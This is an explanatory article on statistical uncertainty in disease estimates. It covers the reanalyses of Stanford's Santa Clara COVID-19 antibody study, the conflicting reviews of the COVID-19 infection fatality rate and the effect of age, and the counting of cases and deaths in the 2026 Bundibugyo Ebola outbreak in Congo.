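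### Reanalyses and the team's revision

Applying the formula with a single value for each error rate hides the uncertainty about those rates. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, instead estimated the infection rate, sensitivity and specificity together, treating all three as unknown. They used the survey's 50 positives, 399 correct results among 401 known negatives, and 103 correct results among 122 known positives. Their 95% interval for the infection rate was 0% to 1.8%.

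The Stanford team's revised version of 27 April used much more evidence about the test: 13 sets of known negatives, with 16 false positives among 3,324 samples, and three sets of known positives. Without reweighting the sample, the team now reported an infection rate of 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. Gelman combined the same data in the same way in a blog post of 1 May 2020, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, and got almost the same interval, 0.7% to 1.9%, so the arithmetic was no longer in dispute.

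The remaining dispute was over whether results from different laboratories could be pooled as if the test performed identically in all of them. The counts listed in Gelman's post suggest that it did not. All 16 false positives came from six of the 13 sets, which together contained 912 samples, a rate of about 1.8%. The other seven sets had none among 2,412 samples. Splitting the sets after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by the statistician Will Fithian, who found that the counts did not fit a constant error rate. If the false positive rate in Santa Clara had been the same as in those six sets, about 58 of 3,330 uninfected people would have tested positive, more than the 50 positives observed.

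Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a hierarchical model, in which each laboratory has its own error rates and these vary around a common average. With enough laboratories, the data show how much the rates vary, but three sets of known positives were too few. Under weak assumptions about the variation, the test in Santa Clara could have missed nearly every infection, and the interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%. When they added the assumption that error rates differ only modestly between laboratories, the interval narrowed to 0.1% to 2.1%. Gelman's blog post, with a slightly different version of that assumption, had given 0.3% to 2.4%.

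Gelman and Carpenter's answer depends on an assumption, and a critic could object that they chose it after their first attempt gave an absurd result. They accept that it depends on the assumption, but reply that every analysis of these data needs one. By pooling the laboratories, the Stanford team had in effect assumed that the variation between them was exactly zero, which is a stronger and less plausible assumption. Changing the assumptions also affected only the width of the interval, while the middle of the estimate stayed at about 1.6%.

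Reweighting caused a separate problem because the county had 58 zip codes and the survey found only 50 positive tests, an average of less than one per zip code. One positive result from a zip code with few volunteers, even a false one, could count as several in the final estimate. The first version also didn't adjust for age. Gelman and Carpenter recommend a statistical model that adjusts for all these characteristics while pulling the estimates for very small groups towards the average. They could only try it on simulated data because the team had not released the individual results. Their intervals therefore describe a population resembling the volunteers, so the fair comparison is with the team's unweighted 0.7% to 1.8%, not the weighted 2.8%.

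Reweighting by sex, race or zip code cannot correct for why people volunteered. The reviewers at Johns Hopkins worried that people who had been ill were more eager to sign up. This can matter a lot when infection is rare. A survey in Luxembourg found antibodies in 35 of 1,807 participants, and 15 of those 35 had already tested positive for the virus, lived with someone who had, or had been in direct contact with an infected person. Ioannidis has argued that healthy people are more likely to volunteer for surveys, which would make estimates too low. Nobody could measure the net effect of these biases in Santa Clara.

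Gelman and Carpenter wrote that the Stanford team's estimates of 50 to 85 infections per confirmed case and an IFR of 0.12% to 0.2% were consistent with the data, but so was an infection rate near zero. In their words, "the number of positive tests in the data is just too small". Nobody believed the true rate was zero, since the county had confirmed cases, but the survey added little to what people already thought about how many infections the clinics had missed. In CHANCE, Gelman suggests that the team could have acknowledged this and said they believed the higher infection estimates for reasons separate from the study.

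#### Toulis's alternative method

Toulis, at the University of Chicago, tried to avoid both the prior assumptions of a Bayesian analysis and the approximations behind ordinary confidence intervals. He set up a grid of possible values for the false positive rate, the sensitivity and the infection rate. For every combination, he calculated how probable each possible set of survey and laboratory counts would be. He rejected the combinations under which the observed counts would be too unusual and kept the rest. Like the bounds in the previous section, this method produces a set of values that were not rejected, without ranking them.

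For Santa Clara, the infection rates that could not be ruled out ran from 0% to about 2%. If the false positive rate was close to 0.5%, the range narrowed to 0.7% to 1.5%. Each percentage-point drop in the false positive rate raised the estimated infection rate by about 1.3 points. The same method gave 13% to 17% for New York State in mid-April. That range was much more useful because infection was much more common there.

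Failure to reject a combination is only weak evidence for it. One combination that Toulis could not reject had no infections, a false positive rate of 1.5% and a sensitivity of 80%. The observed counts were about 23,000 times less probable under that combination than under one with 1.2% infected, a false positive rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, so a Bayesian analysis would give the first combination almost no weight. Toulis favoured the 0.7% to 1.5% range, partly because common sense ruled out zero infections in a county of about two million people.

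#### The final version and an outside check

The Stanford team published its final version under the same title, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021). They now adjusted for age as well, used 14 assessments of specificity and four of sensitivity, and reported results with and without reweighting.

| | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Share with antibodies (95% interval) | 1.2% (0.7–1.8%) | 2.8% (1.3–4.2%) |
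| People infected | 23,000 (14,000–35,000) | 53,000 (26,000–82,000) |
| Infections per confirmed case, with 1,200 cases | 19 (12–29) | 44 (22–68) |
| IFR if about 100 people died | 0.43% (0.29–0.71%) | 0.19% (0.12–0.38%) |

The last two rows come from dividing the team's estimates of infections by the number of confirmed cases, and dividing the study's original figure of 100 deaths by those same estimates. The intervals account only for uncertainty about infections. Even with the number of deaths fixed, the IFR changes by more than a factor of two depending on whether the data are reweighted. The team's written conclusion had also become much milder, and few of their critics would have disagreed with it. They said that COVID-19 was probably more widespread than the case count indicated and that the county was far from herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for an epidemic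 to decline.

Other evidence from the area suggests that the reweighted figure of 2.8% was too high. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in one of 1,000 San Francisco Bay Area blood donors (0.1%) in early April 2020, and in one of 387 patients (0.26%) hospitalized for non-respiratory conditions. Allowing for chance, the rates could have been as high as about 0.6% and 1.4%. Blood donors and hospital patients are not typical residents, and the Bay Area is larger than Santa Clara County, but these results are hard to reconcile with 2.8% and fairly easy to reconcile with a rate of 1% or less.

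Gelman and Vehtari have since used the data for a textbook chapter on building a hierarchical model, in the notebook *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (2022, revised March 2026).

### Why reviews of the fatality rate disagreed

By autumn 2020 there were dozens of antibody surveys, and several researchers combined their results. Ioannidis, who in March had criticised governments for acting without reliable data, published his review in WHO's *Bulletin* in October. *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* gives a median IFR of 0.27% across 51 locations, or 0.23% after a correction. *Statistical techniques to estimate the SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rate* (Mieskolainen, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and Lea Merone had estimated 0.68%, with an interval of 0.53% to 0.82%. *The COVID-19 pandemic*, a review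 of the public health literature, cites the same two researchers for a figure of about 1% in studies at low risk of bias.

Meyerowitz-Katz then joined a larger project on how age affects the IFR. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (Levin, Hanage and colleagues, 2020) reported IFRs ranging from about 0.5% in Geneva and Salt Lake City to 2.7% in Italy. *Inferring the COVID-19 infection fatality rate in the community-dwelling population* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) re-examined the IFR using two separately compiled lists of surveys.

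| Review | Evidence admitted | Deaths counted up to | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis | 82 estimates from 51 locations, including blood donors and patients | 7 days after the survey's midpoint | median of 0.27% |
| Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone | 25 estimates from surveys and models | 10 days after the survey's end | average of 0.68% |
| Levin and colleagues | 27 studies of 34 locations in advanced economies | 4 weeks after the survey's midpoint | a rate for each age |
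| Campbell and Gustafson | 19 and 28 surveys with random sampling | a range, from 14 days after the start to 14 days after the end | 0.31% and 0.32% at the world's average age and income, excluding care homes |

#### Which surveys to include

Only 24 of the 61 published studies in Ioannidis's review aimed for a random sample of the general population, and 11 tested blood donors. He included donors but acknowledged that they tend to be healthier than other people, so surveys of them may underestimate infections and overestimate the IFR. Levin and colleagues excluded donors and cite evidence from England that surveys of them can overestimate infections. In early June 2020, 8.5% of English blood donors had antibodies, compared with 5.4% of a representative sample. In the Bay Area, as described above, donors had a very low rate. The direction of the error evidently varies from place to place,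 which is a good reason to leave donors out when better data exist.

Tokyo is a more extreme example. Researchers there found antibodies in 41 of 1,071 patients at urgent care clinics, or 3.8%. Ioannidis applied this rate to the city and estimated 532,450 infections. Levin and colleagues point to a random sample of nearly 2,000 Tokyo residents in which only two people had confirmed antibodies, a rate of 0.1%. That rate would mean about 14,000 infections in the same population and an IFR 38 times as high. One location has little effect on a median across 51, but several of the other studies in the review also used patients, employees or shoppers.

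Ioannidis objected that several of the random surveys his critics preferred took place where the virus had killed unusually many people, which could select for places with a high IFR. He also noted that random surveys miss people whom researchers cannot reach, including some of the most vulnerable. Levin and colleagues have a partial answer, because they included Australia, Iceland, South Korea, Lithuania and New Zealand, where outbreaks were relatively small and contact tracing had found most infections. The IFRs at each age in those countries were in line with the rest.

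#### Which deaths to count

Antibodies and deaths appear at different times after infection, so a reviewer has to decide how long after a survey to keep counting deaths. In New York State, there were 20,212 confirmed deaths at the midpoint of the antibody survey and 28,663 four weeks later. Using the later count raises the estimated infection fatality rate by 42%. In Spain, where the outbreak had already subsided, the same choice changes the estimate by only 1%.

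Neither one week nor four weeks is clearly the right time to keep counting deaths after a survey. The median patient in the Bay Area study developed antibodies 10 to 11 days after falling ill. Levin and colleagues put the average time from symptoms to death at 12 to 15 days, and reporting the death took another seven. On those figures, the average death is reported about 8 to 12 days after antibodies appear, so one week is probably a little too short. Counting for four weeks includes the slowest deaths, but where the virus is still spreading, it also includes deaths among people infected too late for the survey to detect. Levin and colleagues excluded surveys if the death toll more than tripled in those four weeks, which removes only the worst cases.

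Unrecorded deaths are a larger problem in some countries than in others. Campbell and Gustafson cite estimates that excess deaths were 2.4 times the official COVID-19 toll in Iran and 4.5 times in Russia. Ioannidis found that the corrected median IFR was 0.09% in places where COVID-19 had killed a below-average share of the population and 0.57% in places with more than 500 deaths per million. Part of this difference may be real, but failing to record deaths lowers both a place's reported death toll and its estimated IFR, so the pattern is weak evidence that the virus was milder in places with low reported tolls.

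Care homes account for another part of the disagreement. Levin and colleagues estimated an IFR of 1.90% for Spain, including deaths in care homes. Campbell and Gustafson left those deaths out and got 0.77%. Both figures could be right. The first is more relevant to the total number of deaths, and the second to the risk for people who live at home.

#### Corrections and intervals

Ioannidis lowered his IFRs because he assumed that surveys measuring only one or two of the three main antibody types had missed some infections. He raised the infection rate by a tenth for each type a survey had not measured, but acknowledged that the right size for this correction was uncertain. The correction explains the change from 0.27% to 0.23%, so it accounts for little of the gap between the reviews. Correcting for ordinary test error can raise the IFR instead. In Italy's national survey, doing so removed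 some false positives and raised the IFR estimate from 2.3% to 2.7%.

He published no uncertainty interval for the median, so readers cannot tell how much confidence to place in it. Levin and colleagues did publish intervals, but Campbell and Gustafson argue that those for individual surveys were too narrow because they ignored chance variation in the number of deaths. In the German town of Gangelt, for example, seven people had died among an estimated 1,950 infected, an IFR of about 0.37%. Researchers first gave an interval of 0.29% to 0.45%, which allowed only for uncertainty in the number of infections. When they also allowed for the chance that four or eleven people might have died instead of seven, the interval widened to 0.17% to 0.77%.

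### How age changes an average IFR

The largest reason for different IFRs is that the risk of death rises steeply with age. Levin and colleagues summarise it in one equation, in which the IFR is a percentage and age is in years:

log₁₀(IFR) = −3.27 + 0.0524 × age

For a 65-year-old, the right-hand side is 0.136, and 10 to the power of 0.136 is about 1.4, so the IFR is 1.4%. Each additional ten years of age multiplies the risk by about 3.3.

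| Age | IFR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% |
| 25 | 0.01% |
| 55 | 0.4% |
| 65 | 1.4% |
| 75 | 4.6% |
| 85 | 15% |

Two populations can therefore have very different average IFRs even if the virus is equally dangerous to people of the same age in both. Suppose that infection kills 0.2% of people under 65 and 5% of people 65 and over. In one town, 5% of residents are 65 or over, and in another, 25% are. The virus infects 10,000 people in each town, at the same rate in every age group.

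| | Younger town | Older town |
|---|---|---|
| Infections under 65 | 9,500 | 7,500 |
| Deaths under 65 | 19 | 15 |
| Infections at 65 and over | 500 | 2,500 |
| Deaths at 65 and over | 25 | 125 |
| Average IFR | 0.44% | 1.40% |

The older town's IFR is more than three times as high, although infected people of the same age group face the same risk in both towns. Behaviour can also change the average IFR without changing the risk for any infected person. If older people in the second town stay at home and are half as likely as younger people to catch the virus, the average falls from 1.40% to about 0.89%.

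Levin and colleagues made a similar comparison for the United States, using two scenarios in which about 20% of the population catches the virus. If infections are spread evenly across ages, nearly 900,000 people die and the IFR is about 1.3%. If older people largely avoid infection, about 350,000 die and the IFR is about 0.5%. An IFR from a survey of one city therefore cannot simply be applied to another, as many people did with the Santa Clara figure.

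Levin and colleagues say age explains nearly 90% of the variation between places in how deadly COVID-19 was, counting both the age structure of each population and differences in infection rates between age groups. Their data came from 16 locations, all in advanced economies. Campbell and Gustafson used surveys from a wider range of countries and tested a cruder measure of age, the share of people over 65, together with national income. These two factors explained about 45% of the variation in one of their lists of surveys and 13% in the other. They did not have infection rates by age, so their result does not refute the higher figure, but it suggests that 90% is too high for the world as a whole.

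Manaus, in Brazil, provides a test outside the countries that Levin and colleagues used. About 66% of its 1.8 million residents had been infected by August 2020, and nearly 90% were under 50. The age equation predicted an IFR of 0.22%, and dividing the city's confirmed deaths by its infections gave about 0.2%. The two figures are close, but if many deaths in Manaus went unrecorded, the true IFR was higher than age alone would predict.

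### Which early claims held up

Campbell and Gustafson made two estimates for each population, one from each list of surveys, covering people living outside care homes in mid-2020, before vaccines. The estimates were 0.31% and 0.32% for a population with the world's average age and income, 0.43% and 0.41% for the United States, and 0.67% and 0.51% for the European Union. Their 95% intervals are wide. The interval for the 0.31% estimate, for example, is 0.16% to 0.53%. They also cite a group led by Nicholas Brazeau, which estimated 0.23% for a typical low-income country and 1.15% for a typical high-income one.

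The gap between Ioannidis's median of 0.27% and the world figure of about 0.32% is wider than it appears, because his figure includes deaths in care homes and the world figure does not. His median also gives a small region and a large country equal weight, so it is a poor estimate of the average risk for all infected people. It is a mistake to use 0.27% as the IFR for a country with many old people, or 1% for a country with few.

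The Stanford team was right that clinics had missed most infections. In New York City, an estimated 1.6 million people had caught the virus by late April 2020, about seven times the 220,000 recorded cases. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA*, a household survey of the Seattle area in August 2020, when tests were easier to get, found about five infections for every recorded one. Bruce Aylward, who had seen no evidence of many hidden infections in China, was wrong if he expected the same elsewhere. But even the final version of the Stanford team's own paper did not support its claim of 50 to 85 infections per recorded case. The central estimates in that version work out to 19 and 44.

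The Stanford IFR range of 0.12% to 0.2% was too low for the United States as a whole. By 22 May 2020, New York City had 17,336 confirmed COVID-19 deaths among 8 million residents, so even if every resident had been infected, its IFR would have been 0.22%, above the Stanford range. An estimated 1.6 million residents had been infected, which puts the city's IFR at about 1%. The King County survey gave about 0.8%. Rates near 0.2% were plausible for much younger populations, such as that of Manaus.

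High-end figures were worse estimates of the IFR. The 3.4% that many people took from WHO's briefing in March 2020 was above every estimate for a whole location in the review by Levin and colleagues, including Italy's 2.7%. The figure of about 1% that the US Congress heard that month was much more accurate for the first wave in rich countries. Levin and colleagues also found that their results by age were generally consistent with two modelling studies from early in the pandemic, which had far less data.

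COVID-19 rarely killed children and young adults, and Ioannidis's median IFR of 0.05% for people under 70 reflects this. But it was wrong to conclude that only the old and frail had reason to worry. Levin and colleagues estimated an IFR of 0.75% for people aged 55 to 64. In England, someone of that age who caught COVID-19 was more than 200 times as likely to die of it as to die in a car accident in a given year.

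The IFR also changed during 2020, and researchers disagree about how much. Campbell and Gustafson cite one model in which the US rate fell from around 1% in March to about 0.25% in December. They also cite a national antibody survey from August to December that put the rate for adults at 0.85%. Excluding children raises the second figure only slightly, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile. All of these estimates cover the period before vaccines and later variants, so none of them gives the risk from an infection today.

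## Counting cases and deaths in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

In the disputes over COVID-19, the main unknown was the number of infections, and death counts in rich countries were at least roughly right. The Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared on 15 May 2026 is harder to measure because health workers have probably missed many infections and deaths. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola that spreads through body fluids such as blood and vomit and has no approved vaccine or treatment. Most cases have been in Ituri and North Kivu, eastern provinces where insecurity hampers health teams and some families refuse tests. Early reports put the fatality rate at around 10%, but by December it was almost 50%.

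### How the crude fatality rate rose

WHO publishes running totals for the outbreak. The first row of the table comes from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) and the last from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The rows between them come from three other bulletins in the same series. The last column shows the deaths added since the previous row divided by the cases added since then.

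| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Crude CFR | New deaths ÷ new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | 17.7% | – |
| 12 August | 4,665 | 2,184 | 46.8% | 50% |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 48.3% | 52% |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | 48.2% | 48% |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49.5% | 52% |

The crude case fatality rate (CFR) more than doubled between June and August and has changed little since. The last column stays close to 50%, so the low figures come from the first weeks of the outbreak.

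Many people first heard how deadly the virus was during those weeks. The early figure of around 10% that Geddes discusses was well below the 32% and 36% from the two previous Bundibugyo outbreaks. On 18 June The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the virus "kills about a quarter of those infected". A few days earlier, Reuters' *True scale of Congo Ebola outbreak still unknown one month in* (2026) had given totals of 782 confirmed cases and 181 deaths, a crude CFR of 23%. If The Star based its figure on totals like these, it treated a crude CFR as an infection fatality rate (IFR), as many readers had done with WHO's 3.4% in 2020. The Star's figure was also only about half of what the crude CFR would soon become.

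### Deaths that had not yet happened

As with COVID-19, the delay between cases and deaths makes the crude CFR too low while an outbreak is growing. The size of the error depends on how long the delay is and how fast the outbreak is growing.

Suppose that confirmed cases double every T days, that a share f of confirmed patients eventually die, and that each death comes d days after confirmation. Deaths to date are then f times the number of cases confirmed by d days ago. That number is smaller than today's by a factor of 2^(d/T), so

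crude CFR = f × 2^(−d/T)

The next table is an illustration with invented values, in which half of patients die and each death comes ten days after confirmation.

| Cases double every | Crude CFR when the final CFR is 50% |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 19% |
| 14 days | 30% |
| 28 days | 39% |
| 60 days | 45% |

The real outbreak slowed in a similar way. Figures from BlueDot (2026), a company that tracks infectious diseases, imply about 100 confirmed cases on 22 May. There were 515 by 6 June, so confirmed cases were doubling every six or seven days, although some of this growth probably came from laboratories catching up with untested patients. From 12 August to 6 October, the doubling time was about 60 days. With the same invented values for f and d, the formula gives a crude CFR of about 17% for early June and 45% for the autumn, close to the recorded 17.7% and 48.2%.

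That match could be a coincidence, since ten days and 50% are only assumptions. Counts of patients are better evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Confirmed Ebola cases in Congo outbreak top 1,000 with 254 deaths* (2026) reported 1,003 people with confirmed infections by 21 June. Of these, 254 had died, 100 had recovered and at least 365 were in hospital or isolation. Their final CFR could have been between 25%, if nobody else died, and 90%, if everyone who had not yet recovered died. If a third of the 365 patients died, it would have been at least 37%, and if half died, at least 44%. Delayed deaths could therefore explain between half and three-quarters of the rise from 25% in late June to 49.5% in December.

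Dividing deaths by the number of people who have either died or recovered usually gives too high a figure during an outbreak, although it seems to avoid the delay. Patients often take longer to recover and go home than to die, and someone who gets better at home may never be counted as recovered. This calculation gave 72% on 21 June and 64% on 2 December, when there were 3,512 recoveries. Another 2,829 confirmed cases had neither outcome on 2 December. That is about six weeks of new cases at the pace of the preceding two months, which is a long time for an Ebola patient to remain ill, so some outcomes are probably missing from the records. The CFR would be 49.5% if all 2,829 people survived and 72% if they all died.

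### Deaths outside treatment centres

The formula assumes that doctors confirm a case before the patient dies. In this outbreak, many people died before they reached a treatment centre. Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO Official* cites an analysis that found roughly 70% of the first 400 deaths occurred outside treatment centres. In August, allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a UN News report, put the share of deaths in communities far from care at 60% to 70%. According to WHO, 372 deaths were reported between the bulletins of 25 September and early October, of which 264 (71%) were in communities.

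If a laboratory confirms an infection only after death, the case and the death enter the count at about the same time, so there is no delay to correct. If this had been true of 70% of deaths in early June, and the other 30% had followed the ten-day delay, the crude CFR on 6 June would have been about 40%, compared with the recorded 17.7%. This calculation is too extreme, because some people who died outside treatment centres must have tested positive while they were alive. But it suggests that the early CFR was low partly because the count was missing deaths that had already happened.

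Kigonze, a camp for displaced people in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, shows how this could happen. Dawn's *Dozens of deaths at Congo camp suggest Ebola could be spreading fast* (2026), a Reuters report, describes at least 30 deaths there between the start of May and 20 June. People in the camp had refused testing until 18 June. All of the dead had symptoms such as fever, headache and vomiting, which Ebola and many other illnesses can cause. Tests confirmed Ebola in only some of the dead.

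A CFR based on confirmed cases leaves untested deaths out of both the death count and the case count. Including one raises the CFR, because it adds one death and one case. A few dozen such deaths have little effect once an outbreak is large. In September, allAfrica carried a Radio France Internationale report that teams in Ituri had been unable to test 42 bodies. If all 42 people had died of Ebola, including them would raise the CFR for 7 September from 48.3% to 48.7%. In early June, when the total was 91 deaths, 42 more would have raised it from 17.7% to 23.9%.

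Testing the dead can also make the CFR too high. In a hypothetical group of 100 infected people, 40 die. Clinics find 30 of the 100 while they are alive, and 12 of those patients die. The clinics miss the other 70, of whom 28 die, and burial teams test half of those 28 bodies. The official count is then 44 cases and 26 deaths, a CFR of 59%, although only 40% of the infected people died. The count leaves out the 42 survivors whom the clinics missed, because burial teams test only people who have died.

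If teams tested a growing share of bodies from June to August, that would have raised the crude CFR even if the risk of death stayed the same. The share of recorded deaths that occurred outside treatment centres gives little sign of this. It was about 70% among the first 400 deaths and 71% in early October. But it may have been lower in the first weeks, when the count was smallest and the CFR was lowest.

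Poor access to care probably also keeps the fatality rate high. WHO linked September's 48.3% rate to late detection and difficulty getting early and adequate treatment. A rough calculation supports this. If 30% of the 6,209 deaths recorded by December and all 3,512 recorded recoveries were in treatment centres, about 35% of patients with a known outcome there had died. This is close to the rates in the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. But people who survive long enough to reach a treatment centre may have been less ill, so treatment may not explain all of the lower rate.

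Uganda's early figures are harder to interpret. By 6 June, Uganda had 19 confirmed cases, two of them fatal, for a crude CFR of 10.5%. With so few patients, the 95% interval for chance variation alone is about 1% to 33%, and some of the 19 may still have been ill.

### Estimating the size of the outbreak in May

Within days of the declaration, researchers suspected that the outbreak was larger than the official count. Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) reported this conclusion when there were 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), from Imperial, WHO and institutions in the affected countries, updated the analysis on 20 May, when the Congolese count was 516 suspected cases, including 131 deaths. Laboratories had confirmed eight cases from 13 samples, and Uganda had confirmed two more among people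 who had travelled from Ituri.

McCabe and colleagues estimated the number of cases in two ways. One used the two infected travellers. If researchers know how often people cross the border and how long an infection remains detectable, they can work out how many infections would be needed to produce two detected cases abroad:

total cases = cases detected abroad ÷ (daily chance of crossing × days when the infection is detectable)

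For illustration, suppose that 0.05% of residents cross into Uganda each day and that an infection is detectable for ten days. Each infected person then has a 0.5% chance of appearing in Uganda's count, so two detected cases imply about 400 in total. With so few detected cases, the estimate is very uncertain. Two cases could appear by chance when the expected number was anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the 95% interval for the total would be roughly 50 to 1,400. BlueDot used exported cases in a similar way and estimated 359 cases on 22 May, with an interval of 74 to 1,048.

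The other method worked backwards from deaths. McCabe and colleagues assumed that the records captured suspected deaths more completely than cases. They took the CFR and the time from first symptoms to death from earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks and made assumptions about how fast the epidemic was growing. A simple version is the delay formula in reverse:

total cases = (deaths ÷ CFR) × 2^(d/T)

Here d is the time from first symptoms to death. The table below applies this formula to the 131 suspected deaths, with an invented delay of ten days. A CFR of 34% is midway between those of the earlier outbreaks.

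| Final CFR | Cases double every 14 days | Cases double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 630 | 1,040 |
| 50% | 430 | 710 |

McCabe and colleagues' two methods gave broadly similar results. They concluded that there had been about 400 to 900 cases, but they could not exclude more than 1,000. They listed their main assumptions, including that transmission was largely confined to Ituri and North Kivu, that their data on travel to Uganda were adequate, and that this outbreak resembled earlier ones.

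#### Did the agreement show under-detection?

McCabe and colleagues wrote that the agreement between two independent methods strengthened their confidence in "substantial under-detection". But the 516 suspected cases lie inside the range of 400 to 900. If every suspected case was Ebola, the true number was between 0.8 and 1.7 times the suspected count, so the range includes the possibility that health workers had missed nobody. BlueDot's central estimate of 359 was below the suspected count.

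The conclusion that the outbreak was under-detected is easier to defend if many of the suspected cases were not Ebola. Eight of 13 samples (62%) tested positive, which would mean about 320 real infections among the 516 suspected cases. An outbreak of 400 to 900 cases would then be 1.3 to 2.8 times that number. But with only 13 samples, the 95% interval for the share of positives is about 32% to 86%, and the laboratory may have received samples from the patients who most resembled Ebola cases. At 86%, there would be 444 real infections among the suspected cases, and an outbreak of 400 to 900 could still mean little or no under-detection.

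The later death counts suggest that suspected totals were a poor guide. On 6 June, WHO reported 91 deaths among confirmed cases, 40 fewer than the 131 suspected deaths of 20 May, even though the outbreak had grown for another 17 days. Some of the 131 people had probably died of other causes, and others may have died of Ebola without being tested. The calculation from deaths started with too high a number if many of the 131 had died of other causes, but that number could have been too low if the suspected count had also missed many Ebola deaths.

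Agreement between two methods is most informative when each gives a narrow range and their errors are unrelated. Here both ranges were wide, so some overlap was likely even if one method was badly wrong. The agreement made a total of several thousand less likely, if the assumptions held, but it could not show that the total was above 516.

Later evidence supports the belief that cases had gone unnoticed. In June, NPR's *Inside Ebola country* reported that the virus had probably been circulating for weeks before the declaration. By August, Mohamed Janabi, WHO's regional director for Africa, had cited genetic sequencing as evidence that the outbreak began three months before the declaration, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). McCabe and colleagues were probably right about under-detection, even though the agreement between their methods was weak evidence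 for it.

### Short trips and travel for treatment

The estimate from exported cases also depends on who crosses the border, why they cross and how long they stay. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026) re-examined the method for this outbreak in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*. Kim and Donnelly had recently worked on a hantavirus outbreak linked to a cruise ship, where the length of each cruise affected the chance of detecting an infection during the trip. Kim realised that length of stay could have the same effect for travellers crossing the border with Uganda.

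In border monitoring data, 64.7% of trips to Uganda from Ituri and North Kivu lasted less than a day and 90.6% lasted a week or less, according to Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak*. An infected trader who crosses in the morning and goes home in the afternoon will probably not fall ill and be tested in Uganda. Accounting for these short trips raises the estimate of the outbreak's size, because each case detected in Uganda could represent many more infected travellers than the usual method assumes.

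The purpose of the trips can instead make the estimate too high. The usual method assumes that being infected does not change a person's chance of travelling. At the time of the analysis, everyone with a confirmed imported case in Uganda had crossed the border for medical care. If illness makes people more likely to cross, two detected cases can come from a much smaller outbreak than the method would estimate.

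Accounting for both facts leaves the method with very little data. If every detected traveller crossed because of illness, Uganda had detected no infections among ordinary travellers. A count of zero can support an upper bound on cases but not a lower bound, and the expected number of detections could still be as high as about three. With the invented 0.5% chance of detection used above, the upper bound would be 600 cases. If only one in ten infected travellers stayed in Uganda long enough for a doctor to detect the infection, it would be 6,000.

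Kim and colleagues estimated an upper bound and report that trip length and care-seeking changed their estimates substantially. The exported-case estimate could therefore have been much higher or lower under more realistic assumptions about travel, and its closeness to the estimate from deaths may have been partly luck. This weakens the argument that the two estimates are reliable because they agree, but it does not settle how many people had Ebola in May.

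### Was the outbreak three times its official size?

By August, confirmed cases were approaching 5,000, and the question had shifted to how many infections the much larger response was still missing. Cullinan (2026), in *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size*, reported that Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, had warned that "only 30-40% of cases" were being detected. Boum attributed the estimate to experts and academics, but Cullinan's article does not describe their method, so readers cannot check it as they can check McCabe and colleagues' assumptions.

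There were good reasons to think the response was missing many infections. Boum explained that Bundibugyo causes milder symptoms than Zaire, the best-known species of Ebola, and usually no bleeding, so it is easier to mistake for other diseases. He also said that health workers were tracing only about 16% of patients' contacts. This evidence doesn't show how many infections were missed, so the outbreak could have been twice its official size or four times.

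Even if the 30% to 40% detection estimate was right, we could not calculate the IFR without knowing how many of the missed cases died. On 17 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported 4,945 cases and 2,325 deaths, a crude CFR of 47%. If those cases were 30% to 40% of all infections, there were 12,400 to 16,500 infections. The IFR would be 14% to 19% if none of the undetected people died, and 47% if they died as often as recorded patients. It would be higher if they died more often because they had no treatment. Boum's point about mild symptoms suggests a lower figure, but the many deaths outside treatment centres suggest a higher one.

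Those deaths are hard to count consistently. Boum said that 97% of deaths in the previous week had occurred in the "community", but explained that the term included ordinary health facilities as well as homes. The 97% is therefore not the share of people who died without seeing a doctor.

### The burials in Bunia

A count of burials can include deaths that no laboratory or clinic recorded. On 24 November, Reuters' *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026) reported that gravediggers in Bunia had been burying far more people than the official Ebola records could account for. Reuters journalists estimated the number of new graves from satellite images of several cemeteries. According to *RDC* (2026), an account by the Senegalese news site Leral, the journalists found that excess deaths in Bunia in mid-2026 were seven times the number of deaths officially attributed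 to Ebola.

Some of the excess probably had other causes. People with malaria or difficult pregnancies may have died because they stayed away from clinics for fear of Ebola. Displaced people may have increased the city's population and so its normal number of deaths. Patients from other towns may have died in Bunia. Some families who would once have buried relatives at home or in their villages may have used the city's cemeteries instead, which would add graves but not deaths. Leral's account includes no estimate of how much of the gap each factor might explain.

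Suppose there were 100 official Ebola deaths and 700 excess deaths in all. If none of the other 600 people died of Ebola, the official count was complete, but if all of them did, it included only one Ebola death in seven. Applying Boum's detection rate of 30% to 40% to deaths gives 250 to 333 Ebola deaths, or 36% to 48% of the excess. His estimate and the burial analysis can therefore both be right if more than half of the excess deaths had other causes, or if Bunia's records were worse than average in the middle of the year.

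The analysis is strong evidence that many more people died in Bunia than the official Ebola figures show, and it fits the reports of untested deaths in Kigonze camp. It is weaker evidence for any particular number of Ebola deaths. It also cannot give the fatality rate, because cemetery data leave out people who recovered.

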